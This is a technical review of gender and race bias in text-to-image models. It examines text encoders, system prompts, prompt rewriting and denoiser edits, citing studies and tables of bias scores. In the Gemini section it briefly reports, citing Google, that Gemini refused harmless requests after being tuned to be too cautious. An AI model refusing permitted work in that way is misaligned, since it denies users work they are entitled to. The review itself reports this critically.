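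The four versions of Stable Diffusion in Gupta and Brown's audit appear to offer a way to compare text encoders, because each has a different set. Version 1.5 has OpenAI's CLIP, version 2.1 has OpenCLIP, SDXL has one of each, and version 3 adds T5 to those two. The share of men was lowest in version 3, which might be an effect of T5.

However, comparing these versions doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, because each new version also changed other things. Version 2 had new filters, SDXL had a much larger denoiser, and version 3 had new captions, a new denoiser and new tuning. The poor bias score of PixArt-Σ, which uses only T5, isn't good evidence against T5 either, because that model also had much less training data.

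Stable Diffusion 3 allows an easier test. Esser and colleagues randomly switched off each of its three text encoders during training, so that users could run the model without T5 to save memory. Anyone could generate a few hundred images of nurses with T5 on, repeat them from the same starting noise with T5 off, and compare the proportions of men and women. The rest of the model would stay the same. The result would apply only to a denoiser that has learned to work with all three encoders, but it would be better evidence than a comparison between model versions.

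### The same job in another language

Translating a prompt is another way to change its embedding without changing the denoiser. The German word "Doktor" is grammatically masculine and can mean either a doctor of any gender or specifically a male doctor, while "Doktorin" means a female doctor. An encoder trained on German text could easily place "Doktor" closer to men than it places the English "doctor".

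*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl et al., 2024) gives an example from MultiFusion, a generator that accepts prompts in several languages. With the same starting noise and otherwise equivalent prompts, "doctor" and "Doktor" produced almost identical pictures, but the person's apparent gender changed. Only the prompt differed, so the change must have entered through the text encoder.

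Their full test covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages. Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have gendered nouns, English and Japanese have only gendered pronouns, and Korean and Chinese have no grammatical gender. Native speakers corrected the translations, and five models each generated 100 images for each of 3,630 prompts, over 1.8 million images in all. The researchers measured how far each prompt's images were from an even gender split. If a coin flip decided the gender in each image, a set of 100 would still be about 4 percentage points from even on average.

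All the models showed substantial gender bias, and its size varied between languages for the same occupation. The models use CLIP, a multilingual variant of CLIP, a multilingual T5 or Google's Gemma 2 language model, so the bias appeared with every type of encoder tested. The results can't be used to rank the encoders, because the models also have different denoisers and range from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters.

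Friedrich and colleagues then tried wordings that avoid gendered nouns. Instead of "an accountant", they asked for "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". In German, they also tried the gender star, as in "Student\*in", which combines masculine and feminine forms in one word. These wordings mostly failed to reduce the bias, and sometimes the pictures matched the prompt less well. In the much smaller Midjourney audit, by contrast, describing the work reduced the share of men.

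In most of these prompts, grammar and stereotype point to the same gender, because the masculine noun is also the usual word for the job. Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, separated the two with 200 words in which they conflict. The French word for a guard, "une sentinelle", is feminine even when the guard is a man, and the German word for a tomboy, "der Wildfang", is masculine. The list has 40 words each from French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish, and at least three of five annotators had to agree that each word's stereotype contradicted its grammatical gender.

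The researchers put each word into four prompts and translated the prompts into English and Chinese for comparison. DALL·E 3, Ideogram v3 and FLUX Pro 1.1 each generated four images per prompt in each language, 28,800 in total. Three vision-language models labelled the gender shown in each image, and at least two labels had to match.

| Words | Men with English prompts | Men with prompts in the gendered language |
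|---|---|---|
| Grammatically masculine, stereotypically female | 22% | 73% |
| Grammatically feminine, stereotypically male | 72% | 62% |

English prompts produced pictures that followed the stereotype, while prompts in gendered languages shifted the pictures toward the word's grammatical gender, by 51 points for masculine words but only 10 for feminine ones. Saeed and colleagues conclude that grammatical gender strongly influences who appears in the images. The effect was larger in French, German and Spanish than in Italian and Russian, for which models have less training data. FLUX was the most sensitive of the three generators.

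Grammar probably explains part of the shift, but the lopsided result suggests another cause. In the gendered languages, both groups of words produced mostly men (73% and 62%), as one would expect if the models had partly lost the word's meaning and drawn a typical person instead. Some translations make this more likely. In English, "a gossip" is a person, but the French "commérage" and German "Tratsch" usually mean the talk itself, so a prompt for the face of someone representing "commérage" describes the person less clearly. Chinese also lacks grammatical gender, so the Chinese prompts are a better control than the English ones for the effect of switching from English to another language, but the headline figures compare the gendered languages with English.

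The French prompts also give the encoder several gender cues, since "Une seule", "engagée" and the noun all change with grammatical gender, whereas a user's short prompt might contain only one. With DALL·E 3, the encoder may not receive the original words, because OpenAI rewrites prompts first. If the rewriter turned a masculine noun into "a man", it would produce the same result before the prompt reached the encoder.

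## Language-model encoders, system prompts and prompt rewriting

CLIP and T5 receive only the user's words. In an LLM-conditioned model, the encoder usually processes them after a system prompt, which can change the embedding of a word such as "nurse".

Park and colleagues list the default system prompts of four such models. Qwen-Image's is an instruction to describe colours, shapes, textures and positions. SANA's is to write an "enhanced prompt" with more visual detail, FLUX.2's is to give a structured response about objects and actions "without speculation", and OmniGen2's is only to produce high-quality images. None mentions gender or race, though one of SANA's examples includes "a diverse crowd". However, a detailed description of a nurse would normally include a word such as "she", so an instruction to describe the picture could strengthen the link between "nurse" and women.

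This can happen without prompt rewriting, because the denoiser can use the language model's embeddings directly.

### A thousand prompts at four levels of detail

To test whether LLM-conditioned models are more biased, Park and colleagues built CompBias, a set of 1,024 prompts. It covers 256 occupations at four levels of detail:

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occupation | "a botanist" |
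| 2 | Occupation and one attribute | "a young botanist" |
| 3 | Occupation, attribute and activity | "a young botanist is talking with friends" |
| 4 | Occupation, expanded by a language model | A paragraph about the person, clothes, setting and lighting |

Eight models each generated 10,240 images, ten per prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, FLUX.1 dev and FLUX.1 Kontext use CLIP and T5, while SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2 are conditioned on an LLM. The researchers calculated a fairness discrepancy score, where 0 is an even split, for any of gender, age, race and appearance that the prompt left unspecified.

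The LLM-conditioned models were more skewed on average at every level of detail, and Qwen-Image had the highest score. The LLM-conditioned models also followed prompts better, as measured by CLIP. Both skew and prompt-following increased with detail, which Park and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between fairness and following the prompt.

Part of that trade-off may come from the prompts. Qwen2.5, the language model that wrote the level 4 prompts, often added a gender or an age. It made the agricultural scientist a middle-aged man with a beard and the home health aide a woman in her late 40s. All ten images of the scientist came from the same paragraph, so a generator that followed it well would show ten middle-aged men. If the score counts attributes that Qwen2.5 added, that generator would look more biased than one that ignored them. The added attributes can't explain the results at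 level 1, where the prompt gives only an occupation.

Specifying one attribute also made others less varied. For example, the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. When the vision-language model InternVL3 labelled the images, the race score rose from 0.725 at level 1 to 0.828 at level 2 for Qwen-Image, and from 0.773 to 0.881 for SANA. Age scores fell slightly for both models.

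Like other comparisons of finished models, this one doesn't isolate the effect of the language model, because the two families also differ in training data and size. The gap also depends on the judge and the age categories. GPT-4o rated SANA as less biased than FLUX.1 Kontext. In another test, Park and colleagues divided people into young, middle-aged and older adults, because people shown at work are nearly always adults. SANA scored 0.685, within the 0.667 to 0.699 range of the four older models, but Qwen-Image was still the most skewed at 0.728.

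### Removing the system prompt

In a controlled test, Park and colleagues removed the system prompt from a single model. They first compared the text embeddings of the occupation prompts with those of male words, such as "man" and "he", and female words, such as "woman" and "she". With the system prompt, the average similarities were 0.712 to male words and 0.682 to female words, a gap of 0.030. Without it, they were 0.705 and 0.692, a gap of 0.013. This is good evidence that the system prompt strengthens gender associations in the encoder.

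When asked to write out its interpretation of the neutral prompts, the language model often used gendered words. It used far fewer after the system prompt was removed. This result is harder to interpret because, without an instruction to describe a picture, the language model may write a different kind of text, with fewer words about people. The text is also only indirect evidence of what the embeddings contain, since most of these denoisers never receive it.

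The demographic attributes in this text matched those in the generated images 64% of the time, but two skewed sources can agree that often by chance. If men appeared in 80% of the texts and, independently, in 80% of the images, the two would agree on gender in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The 64% match rate therefore doesn't show that the encoder's assumptions determined who appeared.

The images themselves changed very little. The table shows the skew with the default system prompt, with none, and with FairPro, the researchers' remedy.

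| Model and attribute | Default | No system prompt | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, gender | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 |
| Qwen-Image, race | 0.826 | 0.809 | 0.741 |
| Qwen-Image, age | 0.978 | 0.966 | 0.958 |
| Qwen-Image, appearance | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image, average | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| SANA, gender | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 |
| SANA, race | 0.828 | 0.799 | 0.709 |
| SANA, age | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.933 |
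| SANA, appearance | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.745 |
| SANA, average | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the average skew by about 0.01 in both models, but SANA's gender skew rose slightly. On another set of prompts, SANA's gender skew fell from 0.933 to 0.899, but its age skew rose.

The system prompt seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the two families. On the occupation prompts, using InternVL3's labels, the four older models averaged 0.793, compared with 0.845 for SANA and 0.848 for Qwen-Image. Removing the system prompts lowered SANA's score to 0.832 and Qwen-Image's to 0.844, which closed about a quarter of SANA's gap and less than a tenth of Qwen-Image's. This test might understate the system prompt's influence if the denoisers were trained on embeddings that already reflected it. Training a denoiser without the system prompt would settle this.

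### How FairPro writes a new instruction

FairPro replaces the fixed system prompt with one written for each user prompt:

1. The language model that serves as the text encoder receives the user's prompt and a request to think about what could go wrong under the original system prompt.
2. It looks for likely stereotypes, a lack of diversity and cultural assumptions.
3. It writes a new system prompt to address these problems.
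4. The encoder processes the user's original prompt under the new instruction, and the denoiser generates the image as usual.

For "a female data engineer", the new instruction should keep the person female and encourage variety in her age, race and appearance.

FairPro reduced the average skew from 0.902 to 0.844 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 in SANA. Skew fell much more for gender and race than for age, and both models remained heavily skewed. Writing the instruction took about 1.6 seconds, which slowed generation by 5% in Qwen-Image and 23% in SANA, the faster model.

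Prompt-following fell only slightly on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects. Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.877 to 0.874 and SANA's from 0.785 to 0.784. But because GenEval tests for objects, it could easily fail to detect that a pictured nurse no longer looks like one. On the occupation prompts, prompt-following as measured by CLIP stayed at 0.277 for Qwen-Image but fell from 0.275 to 0.262 for SANA, the lowest of all the variants tested.

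Simpler instructions worked less well than FairPro. With a fixed fairness prompt, the skew on occupation prompts rose from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA. Rewriting the user's prompt while keeping the default system prompt gave 0.850 and 0.862, compared with 0.804 and 0.746 for FairPro. In one example, the rewriter changed "a doctor" to "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which still leaves the doctor's gender and race open. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

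### When the language model makes the picture

In some systems, the language model generates the image itself, without a separate denoiser. It produces a sequence of tokens, much as it does when writing text, and a decoder turns them into pixels. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these systems on 50 occupation prompts, with 160 images for each. The shares of men and women differed by an average of 83 to 90 percentage points, compared with 67 for Stable Diffusion. The more common gender therefore made up about 92% to 95% of the images for a typical occupation, up from 84% for Stable Diffusion. Racial skew was similar to Stable Diffusion's or slightly higher.

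Liu and colleagues attribute most of the bias to the language model. In VILA-U, one of the systems, the image tokens for a neutral prompt were most similar to those for the same prompt with the majority gender added. But image tokens already encode the picture, so tokens for mostly male firefighters would resemble those for "male firefighter" whatever caused the skew. The result makes the decoder an unlikely cause, but it can't show whether the language model learned the association from text or from images.

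A language model's answers about gender poorly predict the gender bias in the images it generates. When given a blank image and asked for the gender of an occupation, Janus often did not choose one, but its generated images had a gender gap of 0.87. Training VILA-U to answer questions about balanced images reduced its gap only from 0.89 to 0.83, while training it to generate such images reduced the gap to 0.27.

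Changing only the prompt also reduced bias in VILA-U. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked for diversity in both gender and race, the gender gap fell to 0.59 and the race score fell from 0.48 to 0.33. This is direct evidence that asking for diversity can affect who appears, though it worked better here than the fixed fairness prompt did in Qwen-Image and SANA.

### How OpenAI added diversity to prompts

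In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique to make DALL·E 2's images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving a race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

With DALL·E 3, OpenAI made prompt rewriting a standard part of image generation in ChatGPT. GPT-4 expanded short requests into detailed prompts, partly to make the pictures more interesting. DALL·E 3 tended to show young, white women, so OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions to make it describe people more diversely when the user's prompt didn't specify such traits.

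OpenAI compared several ways of rewriting prompts, using a combined score for how well they met its guidelines:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 60.8 |
| Tuned instructions, used at launch | 64.0 |
| Tuned instructions and a second rewrite by GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Tuned instructions and a second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

It chose the second option because another rewrite would have made the system slower and more complex. The scores measure only the rewriting, so they don't show how much rewriting changed the demographic skew of the people in the images.

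OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases and conflict with what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to things that weren't human. Specifying one person's race could also change how another person looked. In one example, a prompt described a female violinist of unspecified race beside a male guitarist. When the prompt made the guitarist Asian, the violinist looked Asian too, but making him African had no such effect.

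*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that two researchers published GPT-4 instructions that one of them had obtained in December 2023. The instructions required the model to specify people's gender and ancestry, choosing among ancestries with "EQUAL probability", but the rule was gone a month later.

When Hammad and Sowah sent DALL·E 3 the prompt "A Doctor" through OpenAI's API, the system rewrote it as a long description of a South Asian woman. When they asked it to leave the prompt unchanged, it described a Middle Eastern man in his 40s instead. Women outnumbered men for 28 of their 30 prompts and made up 82% of the surgeons and 78% of the CEOs.

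The audit of Finnish occupations used ChatGPT and found mostly men instead, as did OpenAI's later tests through a chat model. OpenAI had warned in 2023 that ChatGPT and the API applied different safeguards and could give different results, which makes differences in prompt rewriting a more plausible explanation.

### Gemini and historical accuracy

In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate people, about three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

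In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) said that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where that made no sense, and Gemini had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan defended the aim of showing a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want that variety. He didn't say whether the tuning had changed the model's weights, its instructions or users' prompts, so the case shows that a diversity measure can fail badly but not which kind was responsible.

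*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the same problem by adding requests for diversity to prompts about historical events. Each of the 756 entries in its benchmark names a group of participants in an event and lists the races or genders among them. GPT-4o compiled these facts from Wikipedia, and human checkers found about 93% of a sample correct.

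Without a request for diversity, DALL·E 3 correctly included or left out 64.9% of the possible racial groups. Adding either of two diversity requests lowered this to about 56.5%. The average image showed about 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record supports without a request, and roughly two more with one. Some of the extra groups may be FairFace's errors in labelling the people, but these are less likely to explain the increase.

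Wan and colleagues then had a language model look up who took part in the event before the image generator received its prompt. Using information from Wikipedia raised accuracy to about 69%, higher than without any request for diversity. The test somewhat favours their method because the benchmark's answers also came from Wikipedia. The result still suggests that prompts can request diversity without making images historically inaccurate, at least when the facts are easy to find.

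### What current products document

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two on underspecified prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and on prompts where history or context determines who should appear, such as "the founding fathers".

| Result | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
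| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 images | 52% | 85% |
| Expected people shown when context settles who should appear | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o's images were more diverse overall and more accurate when the context called for particular people. The two systems differ in many ways, so the results don't show what caused the improvement. A later OpenAI model, GPT Image 1.5, still generated mostly white people in Balestrio's audit, although the prompts there were even more general.

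OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was to follow any attributes the user specified, even if the result was historically inaccurate. For unspecified attributes, the model was meant to consider the context and show a relevant range of people, not just the most common group. The company hoped eventually to adapt these defaults to the user's location.

OpenAI's newer documentation contains less about representation. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and develop a basic prompt into a more detailed image. This is another step that can affect who appears. Neither that card nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives figures for the gender, race or age of generated people.

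### Whether to add diversity

The best argument for adding diversity to prompts is that leaving them alone isn't neutral. If a user asks for "a doctor" and the model nearly always shows a white man, the model's defaults have determined the doctor's gender and race. Showing other doctors doesn't contradict the request, and users who want a particular person can say so.

But users may still care about details their prompts leave out. Popular AI describes a developer who asked for a girl named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewriter gave the children five different ethnic backgrounds, and the developer wanted to know how to leave ethnicity unspecified. Another user found that a character's ethnicity changed between pictures in a storyboard. A rule that varies people across unrelated requests makes little sense when the user needs the same person in every picture. In 2025, an Adobe Firefly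 user complained that even explicit instructions had failed to prevent unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations.

These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problem is. In a larger study, 1,891 participants tried to reproduce target images. Popular AI reports that automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on this task. That figure covers all the details a rewriter adds, so it can't show how much of the loss came from adding diversity.

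A rewriter that balances one trait can make another less varied. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes a system that tracks which groups have already appeared and adjusts later prompts to include the missing ones. Asking the generator to balance race also improved the gender balance, but made skin tones less diverse.

OpenAI's API now returns the rewritten prompt with each image, according to Popular AI. Auditors can use these prompts to count how often the rewriter specifies a gender or race, and then check whether the images match.

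## Whether the bias sits in the text encoder or the denoiser

If a generator draws only women for "a nurse", the text encoder may be adding gender to the embedding, or the denoiser may be drawing women even when the embedding is neutral. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (Mansi, Kori and Leofante, 2026) calls the first a failure of query understanding and the second a failure of model interpretation.

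Retraining the denoiser with a different encoder would help separate the encoder's bias from the denoiser's, but it is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from edits to finished models. Researchers change the encoder or the denoiser, generate new images and check whether the skew shrinks. They designed most of these edits to reduce bias, but each is also an experiment because the rest of the model stays the same.

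### Measuring the skew before and after the denoiser

*LightFair* compared the skew at two points in Stable Diffusion. For six occupations, the researchers calculated a gap in the text embeddings:

text gap = |similarity("nurse", "male nurse") − similarity("nurse", "female nurse")|

They then generated images from all three prompts, averaged the CLIP embeddings of each set and calculated the same gap. The gap was larger for the images, so they concluded that the encoder introduces bias and the denoiser amplifies it.

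Wu and colleagues found that neutral prompts were closer to masculine prompts than to feminine ones, and their measurements show why this comparison is risky. The table gives that lean as a difference and as a ratio. The difference is the neutral prompt's similarity to the masculine version minus its similarity to the feminine version. The ratio treats 1 minus similarity as a distance, and divides the distance from the feminine version by the distance from the masculine version. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means no lean.

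| Stable Diffusion | Difference, text | Difference, after denoising | Ratio, text | Ratio, after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2.1 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

The denoiser in version 2.0 increased the lean more than tenfold if the lean is measured as a difference, but left it unchanged if it is measured as a ratio. By the ratio, the denoiser in version 1.4 cut the lean by more than half. Text embeddings and pictures have different scales, and in version 2.0 all the text similarities are around 0.98, which leaves little room for a difference. *LightFair* used differences, so its result doesn't establish that the denoiser amplifies the lean.

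Wu and colleagues found bias in the text embedding and concluded that the bias in the images originates there. But the text encoder runs before the denoiser, so any bias it has will appear first, whether or not it causes the bias in the images.

*LightFair* also argues that the denoiser shows little bias of its own when the prompt names a gender. But that shows only that the denoiser can follow an instruction, and the question here is whom it draws when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

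### Changing only the text side

*LightFair* leaves the denoiser unchanged and fine-tunes the text encoder until the embedding of "nurse" is equally similar to the average picture of a male nurse and that of a female nurse. The researchers generated 100 images for each test prompt, such as "Photo portrait of a nurse, a person", and repeated the test five times. A lower bias score means the groups appear in more equal numbers.

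| Model | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The gender edit didn't reduce image quality in version 1.5. FID improved from 275 to 234, and the pictures matched their prompts slightly better. But on 30 more varied prompts from a LAION dataset, the gender score fell only from 0.61 to 0.48.

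The edited encoder takes over only after the first quarter of the denoising steps. When the researchers switched to it earlier, unrelated objects sometimes appeared in the pictures. Switching much later hardly changed the gender balance, because the person's features had already formed. The text embedding therefore still affects gender after the denoiser has begun to lay out the picture.

Sambandham and Schön changed even less of the model. FLUX.1 dev uses both CLIP and T5, and they edited only the single CLIP embedding that summarises the whole prompt. To find a "male" direction, they took ten occupations, subtracted each one's embedding from that of its male version and averaged the results. For each image, they then chose a direction at random and added it to the prompt's embedding:

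edited embedding = original embedding + strength × direction

They compared this with Debias-VL, an older method that adjusts the embeddings to make pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" more alike. The table shows the share of the less common gender in 100 images of each occupation, calculated from the entropies they report.

| Occupation | FLUX.1 dev, unedited | Debias-VL | Random gender direction |
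|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 11% | 30% | about 50% |
| Mechanic | 1% | 28% | about 50% |
| Flight attendant | 8% | 19% | 44% |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% | 37% |

The last column shows that the CLIP embedding strongly influences gender, even when T5 still receives the original prompt. But adding a random gender direction is much like adding "male" or "female" to the prompt, so it would produce a mixture of men and women wherever the model's default came from.

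Debias-VL is a better test of the cause because it doesn't choose a gender for each picture. If the skew came entirely from gender information in the CLIP embedding, removing that information should bring every occupation close to an even split. Debias-VL reduced the skew for mechanics and firefighters, but every nurse still had the same gender. CLIP therefore seems to contribute to the skew for some jobs, while the skew for nurses seems to have another source, which could be T5, the denoiser or an association that Debias-VL failed to remove. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the method raised the less common gender's share from 0% to only 7% for mechanics and 3% for nurses.

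Debias-VL also made the pictures of mechanics less recognisable. Three visual question-answering models' average confidence that each person had the requested job fell from 0.64 to 0.52. Some of the change in gender could be a side effect of this distortion. Adding random directions for both gender and race reduced confidence less, to 0.60 for mechanics. It also raised racial entropy, where 1 is an even split, from 0.08–0.21 to 0.79–0.93 across the four jobs.

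### Changing only the denoiser

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the parts of the denoiser that control gender, age and race. Their method, DiffLens, has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the denoiser's middle layer. This is a network that re-describes the layer's activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.
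2. Use a small classifier to find the features that most affect whether the person looks male or female.
3. Strengthen or weaken those features while the model generates an image.

The researchers first tried adjusting the gender features in P2, a generator of celebrity faces that has no text encoder. P2 normally produces about three men for every seven women. By adjusting these features, they could make the split almost exactly even, reverse it, or produce nearly all men or all women. Adjusting the most active neurons instead barely changed the balance. Individual features corresponded to details such as short hair, a moustache or a face turned to the side.

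P2 is further evidence that a model can have a gender skew without a text encoder, though P2 may simply reproduce the proportions in its training photographs. The features are weaker evidence of where the skew comes from. Any generator that can draw both men and women needs some internal way to represent moustaches, so finding that representation doesn't explain why the model draws more women than men.

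In Stable Diffusion, DiffLens picks a group at random and strengthens that group's features, so it too resembles naming a group in the prompt. It multiplies the features for Black people by 5, but those for Asian and Indian people by only 1.5. Even so, it reduced racial bias much less than gender or age bias.

The line between encoder and denoiser is less clear in newer models. In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, the denoiser processes text and image together, so its layers update their representation of the word "nurse" as well as the picture. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, searched these two models for the layers that carry gender and race:

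1. Generate two pictures from the same starting noise, with prompts such as "a female nurse" and "a male nurse".
2. Generate the female nurse again, but early in the process replace one layer's output for the image with the output from the male nurse's run.
3. Measure how closely the new picture resembles the male nurse. The layer's score is 1 minus the perceptual distance between the two pictures.

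Four layers stood out in FLUX.1 dev (2, 18, 26 and 54) and six in Stable Diffusion 3 (0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22). From the attention patterns, the researchers infer that the earliest of these layers set the image's layout, a middle one processes the word "male" and the late ones spread its effect across the image. But the prompts stated the gender, so the experiment traces how a model follows an instruction. The default gender, used when a prompt doesn't state one, could be set elsewhere.

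Chen and colleagues then trained a small correction for each of these layers and applied it only to the image, early in generation. They tested six images of each of 100 occupations and used DeepFace to label the people. On their scale, 1 means an even split and 0 means everyone belongs to one group.

| Model | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after | Image quality, before and after the gender edit |
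|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.084 | 0.600 | 0.164 | 0.489 | 0.735, 0.725 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.113 | 0.597 | 0.176 | 0.656 | 0.749, 0.739 |

For gender, the score is twice the share of the less common group, so that share rose from about 4% to 30% in FLUX.1 dev. The result may be better than it looks. If the researchers scored each occupation separately, even a generator that chose gender by coin flip would average only about 0.69 out of 1, because six images usually don't split evenly.

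The paper's control experiment weakens the claim that the bias sits in particular layers. Correcting randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3 still raised the gender score to 0.430 and the race score to 0.506, about two-thirds of the improvement from correcting the selected layers.

Another of their experiments, on Stable Diffusion 3, suggests that text and image influence each other during generation. The denoiser's representation of a neutral prompt soon moved towards that of the stereotyped version. When they corrected only the image, the text representation moved back. An association in the text could therefore shape the image, which could then strengthen that association in the text. The experiment doesn't show where this loop begins, since a slight bias from the encoder could start it.

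### Changing both

Mansi and colleagues argue that editing either part alone cannot work well. Because developers usually freeze the encoder, the denoiser learns what to draw for that encoder's exact embeddings. Changing the embedding of "nurse" later gives the denoiser an input unlike those it was trained on, so it may draw something that isn't a nurse. If only the denoiser is edited, the encoder still sends it an embedding skewed towards women, which partly undoes the correction.

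The CO-ALIGN method edits the encoder and then the denoiser. It first trains the encoder until the embedding of "nurse" is equally close to those of "male nurse" and "female nurse", while keeping the two gendered embeddings fixed. It then does the same in the denoiser. The denoiser has no single embedding to compare, so the method represents each phrase by the weights that most affect how well the generated picture matches it. These weights are in the cross-attention layers, which bring information from the text into the picture. Editing the encoder takes about five minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and editing the denoiser takes about three hours.

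They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 by generating 500 images each of nurses, doctors, firefighters and receptionists from prompts such as "face of a nurse". The table gives the unnormalised fairness discrepancy, where lower scores are better. Most of the figures for the other methods are identical to those published earlier by Shi and colleagues.

| Method | Part edited | Gender | Age | Race | FID after the gender edit |
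|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Fine-tuning | Encoder | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 0.412 | 0.579 | 0.207 | 132.6 |
| DiffLens | Denoiser | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 |
| CO-ALIGN | Both | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 98.9 |

A gender score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90/10, and CO-ALIGN's score of 0.032 corresponds to about 52/48. CO-ALIGN's clearest advantage over DiffLens is in race. Its better FID is harder to interpret because FID compares the generated images with a varied set of real faces, so a more even mix of people could improve the score even if no single picture looked better.

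Mansi and colleagues measured coherence by asking a vision-language model whether each picture showed the requested occupation. Two encoder-only and two denoiser-only methods reduced the imbalance but produced many more pictures that did not show the occupation. CO-ALIGN avoided this increase, but the size of the benefit is unclear because the paper describes its rate of failed pictures both as comparable to the unedited model's and as 88% lower.

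These methods differ in much more than which part they edit. The best evidence for the mismatch explanation comes from CO-ALIGN. In the paper's examples, editing only the encoder produces incoherent pictures, and then editing the denoiser makes them coherent. But the results table reports scores only for the combined version.

*LightFair* and the work of Sambandham and Schön show that editing the encoder doesn't have to ruin the images. Both results are compatible with the mismatch explanation. *LightFair* leaves the original embeddings in place while the image forms. Sambandham and Schön move an embedding toward phrases such as "male nurse", which the denoiser can already draw. When they moved it too far, at strengths above 3, the person stopped looking like a nurse.

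CO-ALIGN's edits can also spread to related words. In a separate test on removing nudity, moving two terms closer to "nudity" also moved four unedited terms. An edit to "nurse" might similarly change "midwife".

### Why a successful edit doesn't locate the cause

On the same four occupations, fine-tuning only the text encoder brought gender close to an even split, and so did DiffLens, which changes only the denoiser. Since changing either component alone nearly balanced gender, a successful edit doesn't show which component the bias came from.

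An edit to one part of a model can compensate for a fault in another. Suppose the encoder is neutral, but the denoiser draws women for 80% of nurses. A developer could shift the embedding of "nurse" towards "male nurse" until half the pictures showed men. The output would then be balanced, but the encoder, which had not caused the skew, would now be biased towards men. The fine-tuning method in the table is prone to this kind of compensation because it adjusts the encoder according to the people in the finished pictures.

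Failed edits are ambiguous too. UCE, which rewrites some of the denoiser's cross-attention weights, reduced the gender skew in the test by Mansi and colleagues but slightly increased it, from 0.85 to 0.90, in *LightFair*'s test of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The difference probably reflects the method and the set-up more than where the bias is.

I think these experiments show that both the encoder and the denoiser can control who appears, but not how much each contributes to the default. The theorem in *Bias Begets Bias* doesn't settle this, because CLIP's embeddings of common occupations are not close enough to either gender for it to apply. A better test would be to train two denoisers on the same images, one with the original encoder and one with an encoder edited to treat men and women alike. If both generated mostly women for "nurse", the encoder's bias would not be necessary for the imbalance.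 If only the denoiser with the original encoder did, the encoder would be the cause.

### How well the remedies work on broader tests

A method can do well on a sample of four occupations without making the model much fairer in general. Luo and colleagues tested three other remedies on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using their own set of prompts, which goes beyond occupations. They combined gender, race and age into one score, where 100 is a perfect match with the reference figures.

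| Method | Score | Share of the distance to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.64 | |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | 19% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.29 | 42% |
| PreciseDebias | 93.44 | 51% |

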